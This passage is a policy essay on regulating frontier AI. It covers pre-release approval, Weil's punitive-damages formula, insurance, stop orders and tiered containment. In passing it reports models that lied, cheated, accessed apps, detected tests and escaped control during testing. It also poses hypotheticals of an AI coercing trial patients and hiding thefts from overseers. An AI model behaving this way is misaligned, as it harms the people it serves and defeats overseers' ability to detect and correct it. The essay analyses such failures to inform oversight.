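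*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was expected to improve greatly on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. OpenAI therefore gave up an expected advance in unsupervised work, where those faults would do the most damage.

The decision shows that pre-release tests can reveal bad behaviour in a very capable model, and that a developer will sometimes act on them at a commercial cost. It is weaker evidence of what a developer would do under less scrutiny. OpenAI had stopped its frontier training eight days earlier and was already answering questions from 15 attorneys general. It also set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results, and no American regulator could have blocked the release if the company had decided differently.

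Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the decision was right, because the public never used the model. The case also can't show how many dangerous models pass, because a model that hid its faults well enough would have gone on sale.

### The case against testing for release

In *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (2026), the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica argues that regulators should focus more on what AI models do than on what they could do. Everyone is capable of crime, he points out, but the law punishes people for what they do. To certify a general-purpose model, a regulator would have to anticipate every task, tool and setting, including tools that don't exist yet. Stoica would keep testing as a baseline but concentrate on continuous, independent assessment of models in use. Duties would grow with a system's impact and autonomy, and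 companies that monitored their models, disclosed incidents and fixed faults quickly would get legal protection. Stoica co-founded Databricks and three other technology companies, so he has a commercial interest in how governments regulate AI.

He is right that no test can cover everything customers will do. The comparison with people is weaker, because one criminal can't work in thousands of places at once, as copies of a model can when a developer runs thousands of them. Continuous assessment would also have to begin inside the laboratory, since the 2026 breaches happened during tests.

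In *Regulating AI Development*, a paper from Stanford's Hoover Institution, Koonin (2026) also thinks that safety tests before release are unlikely to work, because the risks are too broad, the models too flexible and progress too fast. His larger objection is that limits on AI would be hard to enforce. Nuclear inspectors have buildings to visit and uranium to count, but anyone can copy a model's weights in seconds. Banks must accept supervision because they need a charter and access to the central bank, whereas an AI company could move abroad or publish its model. Countries would also resist limits on a technology with military value and benefits in medicine, farming and education.

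Koonin would instead make American developers keep detailed records of their tests and incidents and open them to a government body, which could require fixes before a problem became a crisis. He notes that President Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary reviews explicitly rules out mandatory licensing.

His argument is strong against any plan to control AI worldwide, but weaker against requiring approval in one large market. Neither American approval rules nor American fines would reach a foreign laboratory that ignored the American market. A company that moved abroad would still need permission to sell to Americans if the law covered sales as well as training. Publishing a model is the harder problem because it can't be reversed, so a regulator would have to act while the developer still had the only copy.

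### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has moved towards supporting prior approval during 2026. In June, he wrote that governments should have releases "blocked or reversed" if models failed high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of the whole industry.

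Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test every such model. The government could block releases, internal training and internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. It would have to follow a defined administrative process but would not have to prove an imminent catastrophe to a court, as under the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October.

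Amodei would also keep liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes his view that regulation should add to liability and that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Shavell also combines regulation with liability. But Amodei wants companies to pay only when they fail to take reasonable care, so the victims of a careful developer would still bear their own losses.

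The speed limit would make a company wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help build later ones, so that testers had time to find its faults first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that it would delay superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers would keep using the best model they already had. Both estimates come from versions of the same forecasting model, built by the AI Futures Project, so they aren't independent.

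Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as a first step. It has also postponed its next training run from November to January to improve security and alignment (Stanton 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Lifland estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues.

Lifland supports giving the government the power to block models but expects its decisions to be disputed, because the science of risk assessment is immature. He still prefers that to trusting companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits. Amodei has conceded the limits of self-assessment, saying of Anthropic's own risk reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). Outside reviewers can correct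 for that only if they see enough, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pilot program for outside reviewers looks much more restrictive than the access the company promised.

### What each mistake costs

A regulator can mistakenly hold back a safe model or admit a dangerous one. Suppose Heron has a 1% chance of being dangerous and, if safe, would be worth $2 billion a month to society. A check takes one month and holds back a fifth of safe models for another three months. The expected cost of delay is 99% × ($2 billion + 20% × $6 billion), or about $3.2 billion.

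The table shows how much expected harm the check would prevent if Aldgate fixes everything the check finds. A weaker check might catch only 30% of dangerous models because some can detect that they are being tested.

| Harm from a dangerous model | Prevented if the check catches 80% | Prevented if it catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.15 billion |
| $500 billion | $4 billion | $1.5 billion |
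| $5 trillion | $40 billion | $15 billion |

The check costs more than it saves if an accident would do $50 billion of harm, which the richest developers could pay for anyway. Even the weak check is worth having if the accident would do $5 trillion of harm. But passing it would lower the chance that Heron is dangerous only from 1% to about 0.9%, whereas passing the stronger check would lower it to about 0.25%.

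The answer also depends on the 1% chance, which is an invented figure. If the chance were one in 10,000, the stronger check would prevent only $0.4 billion of expected harm even from a $5 trillion accident, and would not be worth the delay. Critics and defenders of approval often disagree about this number, and nobody can settle it from past data because of the deep uncertainty that Carpenter and Ezell describe.

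Checks have other costs. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. Carpenter and Ezell note that most of the cost of drug approval comes from the required experiments, not from the regulator's decision. Small developers would find those costs harder to bear.

A mistaken refusal does less harm if the model is only delayed. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6.1 Astra, in mid-November, so customers waited weeks for a better model. A regulator can reduce the harm further by allowing part of what the developer wants. If it doubted Heron's safeguards, it could let Aldgate sell a version without internet access while the tests continued, and forbid only publishing the weights, the one step that nobody could reverse.

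## Moving punishment earlier: near misses, insurance and stop orders

A government could also keep entry lenient but punish small failures that reveal a large danger, while the developer still has money to lose. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes changing American law to make developers strictly liable for the harm their models cause. Courts would also award punitive damages when a small accident showed that the company had risked a catastrophe too large for it or any insurer to pay for.

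His example is an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its overseers. A hundred patients suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury decides that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Divided among the patients, that would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

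### How the damages are worked out

Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages:

*S* = *N* × (*CP* ÷ *CT*) × (*EP* ÷ *EA*)

*N* is the expected harm from catastrophes that nobody could pay for. *CP* is the plaintiff's own loss, and *CT* is the total expected harm that the company could pay for. *EP* measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury also reduce the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk, and 0.2 if they cut the risk by only 10%. *EA* is the average *EP* over all the injuries.

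Suppose releasing Heron carried a 0.1% chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe, so *N* is $5 billion. Heron then does $10 million of harm. It steals $6 million from bank accounts and hides the thefts, and it overcharges other people by $4 million through billing errors. The thefts are closely tied to the catastrophic risk (*EP* = 1), while the billing errors are not (*EP* = 0.1). *EA*, the average of the two *EP* values weighted by the size of the losses, is 0.64.

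| | Hidden thefts | Billing errors |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | $6 million | $4 million |
| Punitive damages | $4.7 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Punitive damages for a person who lost $10,000 | $7.8 million | $0.8 million |

Without these damages, if Aldgate is worth $100 billion and punishment is certain, a 0.1% chance of losing everything would cost it only $100 million on average. The punitive damages raise that to the full $5 billion. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil also considers sending part of such awards to an AI safety fund, which would reduce the windfall to plaintiffs.

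The table's figures apply only if the small accident was certain to happen. If it had a one in ten chance, the expected harm *CT* was $1 million, and the formula raises the total bill to $50 billion so that Aldgate still pays $5 billion on average. Weil suggests that a court could estimate *CT* from the harm the model actually did. That would leave the bill at $5 billion, and Aldgate would pay only $500 million on average. If the accident had a one in a hundred chance, the correct bill would be $500 billion, five times what Aldgate is worth. The proposal therefore works only if small accidents are fairly common.

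Estimating *N* is the hardest step. For each route to catastrophe, testers would estimate the chance that the model is capable of taking it, and the chance that it would take it if capable. Adding up the expected harms gives a minimum, because testers will miss some routes. The jury should count only what the company knew or should have known at the time, so the accident can help identify which routes to examine but should not raise their estimated probability. A tenfold error in that probability changes the bill tenfold.

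American courts could not easily make such awards today. They usually require malice or recklessness and resist awards many times the compensation. Aldgate's bill would be 500 times the compensation, whereas the state attorneys general backing Tesla's appeal argue that Florida's limit is three times. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) acknowledges that there is also no precedent for charging a company for a catastrophe that never happened. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change.

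### Can lawsuits be the main tool?

van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation if they had to pick between it and tort law. Lawsuits can take years or decades, and most settle without producing a ruling that would guide other companies. Judges sometimes limit liability because it would be enormous. The developers who release most eagerly may also be those who most underestimate the danger, and strict liability could discourage useful AI.

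Weil answers that a statute could set the rules before any case reaches court, and that compulsory insurance would bring in insurers, who would judge the risk more cautiously. He would subsidize AI's wider benefits instead of excusing developers from liability for harm. He also points out that regulators have to estimate the same risks as juries, only earlier and with less evidence. That is a fair reply to the complaint that juries would be guessing, but a jury applying the formula needs a figure for the risk, while a regulator deciding whether to allow a test needs to know only whether the risk is above some limit.

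Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor and member of the 2024 team, has since moved further towards regulation. In September 2024, he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed rules might be premature and that the US should build on tort law. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he says that highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging and calls for regulation before harm occurs. He still wants lawsuits to continue, but under a negligence standard.

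Ramakrishnan rejects Weil's view that negligence law cannot cover the decision whether to build or release a dangerous model at all. Courts already hold that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug too harmful for anyone to take. Ramakrishnan would also let a jury infer negligence when a model did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, so Heron's victims could win without identifying which precaution was missing.

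His strongest argument against relying on lawsuits is that a developer expecting a ruinous judgment has little more to lose, so it may race ahead with riskier work in the hope of earning enough to survive. Large punitive damages after a small accident could create this situation while leaving the dangerous model in the company's hands. A court that imposed them would need a regulator able to stop the company's riskiest work during the appeal.

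### Would companies just remove the warning signs?

A developer facing these damages might try to eliminate the small accidents that lead to lawsuits and do nothing about the large risk. It could train a model to avoid petty theft, for example, without making it any less likely to do something worse.

Weil answers that the formula does not reward this. If Aldgate halves the expected thefts and billing errors but leaves *N* unchanged, its compensation bill falls by half while its expected punitive damages stay at $5 billion. To reduce those, it has to lower *N*. However, a company that eliminates the small accidents entirely would avoid punitive damages, since there would be no case in which to award them.

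This answer holds only if the court uses the expected harm for *CT* and the company can pay. Suppose Aldgate cuts the chance of a small accident from one in ten to one in fifty, while the catastrophe stays as likely as before. The correct bill rises from $50 billion to $250 billion, but Aldgate has only $100 billion, so its expected payment falls from $5 billion to $2 billion. Weil concedes that his proposal works badly if developers expect few warnings, or if the cheapest way to prevent small accidents does little to prevent large ones. In 2024 he saw no strong reason to expect either.

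OpenAI's many losses of control during testing suggest that there are plenty of warnings, at least about escaping agents. But Hugging Face chose not to sue, and a failure inside a laboratory may have no victim. The damages Weil proposes require a plaintiff, so a legislature would have to let a public official claim them when no victim does.

Heavy damages for near misses also conflict with the aviation approach, which waives the penalty for pilots who report them. One way to combine the two is to protect companies from damages when they promptly report a failure that harmed nobody outside the company, and to charge damages when a failure did harm outsiders. If outsiders were harmed, a company that stayed silent and was caught would pay several times as much as one that reported the failure.

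Ramakrishnan suggests further penalties for developers that avoid looking for evidence of harm. A developer that loses a lawsuit would pay extra if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired competent independent investigators. After a catastrophe, its directors and senior managers could be personally liable if the company had no such investigators or had skipped a precaution that a comparable rival used. He doubts that these changes would fully remove the incentive not to look, because any liability makes evidence of harm expensive to a company.

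### Insurance and minimum assets

A law could require a developer to hold enough assets or insurance before it trains or releases a model. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, works out when each rule helps. Suppose a person with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but without insurance the person's expected liability is only $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, a fair premium is $5,000, which may be enough to make the person decide against the activity.

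How insurance affects care depends on whether the insurer can observe precautions. If it can, reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves the person $500 in premiums, compared with $100 of expected liability without insurance. If it can't, the premium is the same however careful the person is, and the insurer pays for the accident. Compulsory insurance can then make people less careful, and a minimum asset rule may be better. But an asset rule also keeps out poorer people whose activity would do more good than harm, so the best minimum is below the full harm. Shavell's model concerns individuals, though he expects many of its results to apply to companies.

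For Aldgate, $30 billion of cover would be enough to make the $300 million containment system worth buying, if courts always made it pay and the insurer could confirm that the system worked. That much cover is 60 times the private insurance an American nuclear site carries. The insurer would also find it hard to confirm that the system worked, given the weaknesses METR found in OpenAI's monitoring.

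Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes how insurers have reduced accidents by inspecting their customers, charging careless ones more, refusing some of them and funding safety research. Insurers have also made accidents more likely by underpricing risk to win business or helping customers hide information. Trout thinks insurers can help most with catastrophes that harm people other than the company's customers, because customers already punish a company for selling a bad product. Insurers could also correct several problems at AI developers, such as overconfident founders and a race for market share.

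Trout therefore recommends an insurance requirement that covers only catastrophic risks, and a specialised insurer for the few major developers. Ideally the developers would own it jointly, so that each would pay for the others' carelessness and have a reason to check on them. He would ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one company they insure, because they leave the risk with that company. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research.

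The ordinary insurance market is moving away from AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites an April 2026 report by The Information that state insurance commissioners have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. A law requiring insurance that nobody sold would amount to a ban. Strict liability could also raise premiums. Geistfeld warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) that it would duplicate people's existing insurance and might cost the people it protects more than the extra safety was worth to them. That concern is stronger for everyday injuries than for catastrophes, because few people are insured against catastrophes.

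No insurer can cover the worst cases. If Aldgate had $30 billion of cover, halving a 2% yearly risk of a $5 trillion accident would save it $300 million a year in premiums but prevent $50 billion a year in expected damage. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. These would bring in more money than insurers have, and the interest rate would show how dangerous investors thought a developer was. The bonds would still cover only a small part of $5 trillion, and investors could misjudge the risk of a disaster that has never happened.

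### More liability or less

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, wants states to adopt strict liability for the largest harms. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would apply when a frontier model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or did more than $1 billion of property damage. Developers that contributed to the same model would be jointly liable, but its users, sellers and hosts would not be liable under the Act.

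This model bill would close several gaps in current law. It covers development and training as well as release, so victims of a worm that escaped from a test could sue without proving carelessness. It adds up deaths and injuries over twelve months, so the 2,000 people hurt by Heron's medical advice could qualify if their injuries were counted. Developers who publish weights would be strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. But the bill does not require insurance, and its strict liability starts at the scale of harm where companies begin to run out of money to pay damages. Heron's theft of $900 million would fall below the threshold, as it does under the state laws, so the bill would do nothing to punish near misses.

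Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, takes the opposite approach to liability. Developers could volunteer for inspection by private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. Those that met a high standard of care would be protected from tort suits over their customers' misuse of their models. Several bodies could compete, and Ball thinks they would adapt faster than a single government regulator. He proposes that they examine the whole company, because developers update their models almost weekly.

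The protection helps a developer most when a criminal uses Heron and vanishes, but the victims would then probably get nothing. Ball's plan could still prevent more harm than lawsuits if inspectors found faults that would never come up in court. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that such shields remove the reason to do more than the standard demands, a particular problem while safety methods are immature. Requiring certified companies to carry insurance for victims would solve part of the problem, at least for harms small enough to insure.

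The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would require less of developers in return for protection from liability. A developer would not be liable for critical harms if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. OpenAI supports the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). Publishing a plan is much weaker evidence of safety than passing an inspection, so the bill would remove a deterrent and put little in its place.

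### Stop orders

Damages and insurance premiums influence a developer's decisions, but someone must also be able to stop a model that is already doing harm. Existing and proposed powers to do this differ in who can order a stop and how much evidence the order requires.

| Power | Who decides | Evidence needed | Does it reach a model in testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's permits for driverless cars | Regulator, with a hearing afterwards | Unreasonable risk to the public | Yes, on public roads |
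| EU AI Act | European Commission | Serious risk, after an evaluation | Disputed |
| Bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 | Court | Imminent catastrophic risk | Unclear |
| Amodei's November 2026 outline | Government, by a set procedure | Unacceptable risk to the public | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Court, at the attorney general's request | Probably a catastrophe that has already happened | Yes |

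The amount of evidence needed to justify a pause depends on the size of the possible harm. Suppose Heron is worth $2 billion a month to society, so a 15-day pause costs $1 billion, and a pause has a 50% chance of preventing a disaster if one is coming. For a $50 billion disaster, the pause is worth ordering if the chance of disaster is at least 4%. For a $5 trillion disaster, 0.04% is enough. A judge asked to find an imminent catastrophe would probably want a much higher probability than that.

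A regulator should therefore be able to order a short pause on suspicion, but should have to justify the pause to a court within days if it wants to extend it. The time limit protects developers from a mistaken or politically motivated order. Acting quickly also takes preparation. California took 22 days to suspend Cruise, while a computer worm could spread around the world in less than a day. A regulator could act within minutes if it had a direct line to a central shutdown system like OpenAI's and held regular drills.

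An order against internal use works only if the regulator knows that the model exists and what it is doing. Developers would have to register models when training starts, and the order would have to cover training runs and internal agents as well as sales. Outside evaluators working at the company could check whether staff had obeyed the order.

Once other people have copied the weights, the state could still tell websites to remove the files and cloud companies to refuse to run them. This would hinder casual users but not a determined group with its own computers. If a thief took the weights, a stop order might shut down the developer's copy and leave the thief's running.

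### Matching the proof to the danger

These tools work best for failures that someone notices and can still stop. Developers should therefore have to prove more beforehand as failures become harder to notice and reverse.

| | Failures show up quickly | Failures stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer can stop the harm and pay for it** | Release without approval, with logs, incident reports and strict liability | Limited release first, with outside audits and comparisons between users and non-users |
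| **Nobody can undo the harm or pay for it** | Proof of containment before testing, compulsory insurance and a shutdown system that works | Approval before each step, and no publication of weights |

A developer would have a reason to place its model in the top row, so it should have to show that the model belongs there. A model that nobody has tested for dangerous capabilities should start in the strictest group. Three invented products show how this would work.

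**A customer-service model.** Aldgate sells a model that answers questions about orders and can issue refunds of up to $200. Its mistakes are frequent enough to notice, the losses are small, and Aldgate can switch it off within minutes, so it needs no approval. Aldgate would keep logs, report leaks of customer data and pay for any harm the model caused, even if Aldgate had not been careless. Customers who wrongly lose a few dollars rarely sue, so a regulator might compare complaints at businesses that use the model with those at businesses that don't. If the product ran on Heron, the limits on its access would matter as much as its job, because a model that could hack would be dangerous if it got past them.

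Aldgate's second product is a coding agent with internet access that writes and installs software for companies. It could break into other people's systems, and a worm could spread before anyone stopped it. Before the first test with a live connection, Aldgate would have to show outside experts that the agent could reach only approved sites, that it couldn't alter its own logs, and that staff could shut down every copy at once. A trial with 200 customers would follow, with compulsory insurance.

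A clean trial would not justify dropping these conditions. By the rule of three, a million tasks without a break-in would still be consistent with up to 300 break-ins a month once customers were running 100 million tasks a month. Aldgate would therefore keep the logs, insurance and shutdown system after general release. Weil's punitive damages suit this product best, because agents have already produced many small failures that point to larger ones. The regulator would pause the agent after a serious near miss, even if nobody had sued.

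Tests show that Aldgate's third model can guide someone with modest training through the hardest steps of making a dangerous virus. A stop order would prevent further conversations but couldn't take back answers the model had already given, which the user might need months to act on. There might be no smaller accident first, so Weil's damages might never apply. No insurer could cover a pandemic.

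Aldgate would need approval before continuing to train the model, using it internally or giving anyone else access. It would have to show that thieves could not take the weights and that skilled attackers could not get past the safeguards. It could not publish the weights. Most of the benefits would still be available, since Aldgate could sell a version without the dangerous biological knowledge. Vaccine researchers who needed the full model would lose the most. The regulator could let them use it at approved laboratories, where Aldgate would know who they were and record every request.
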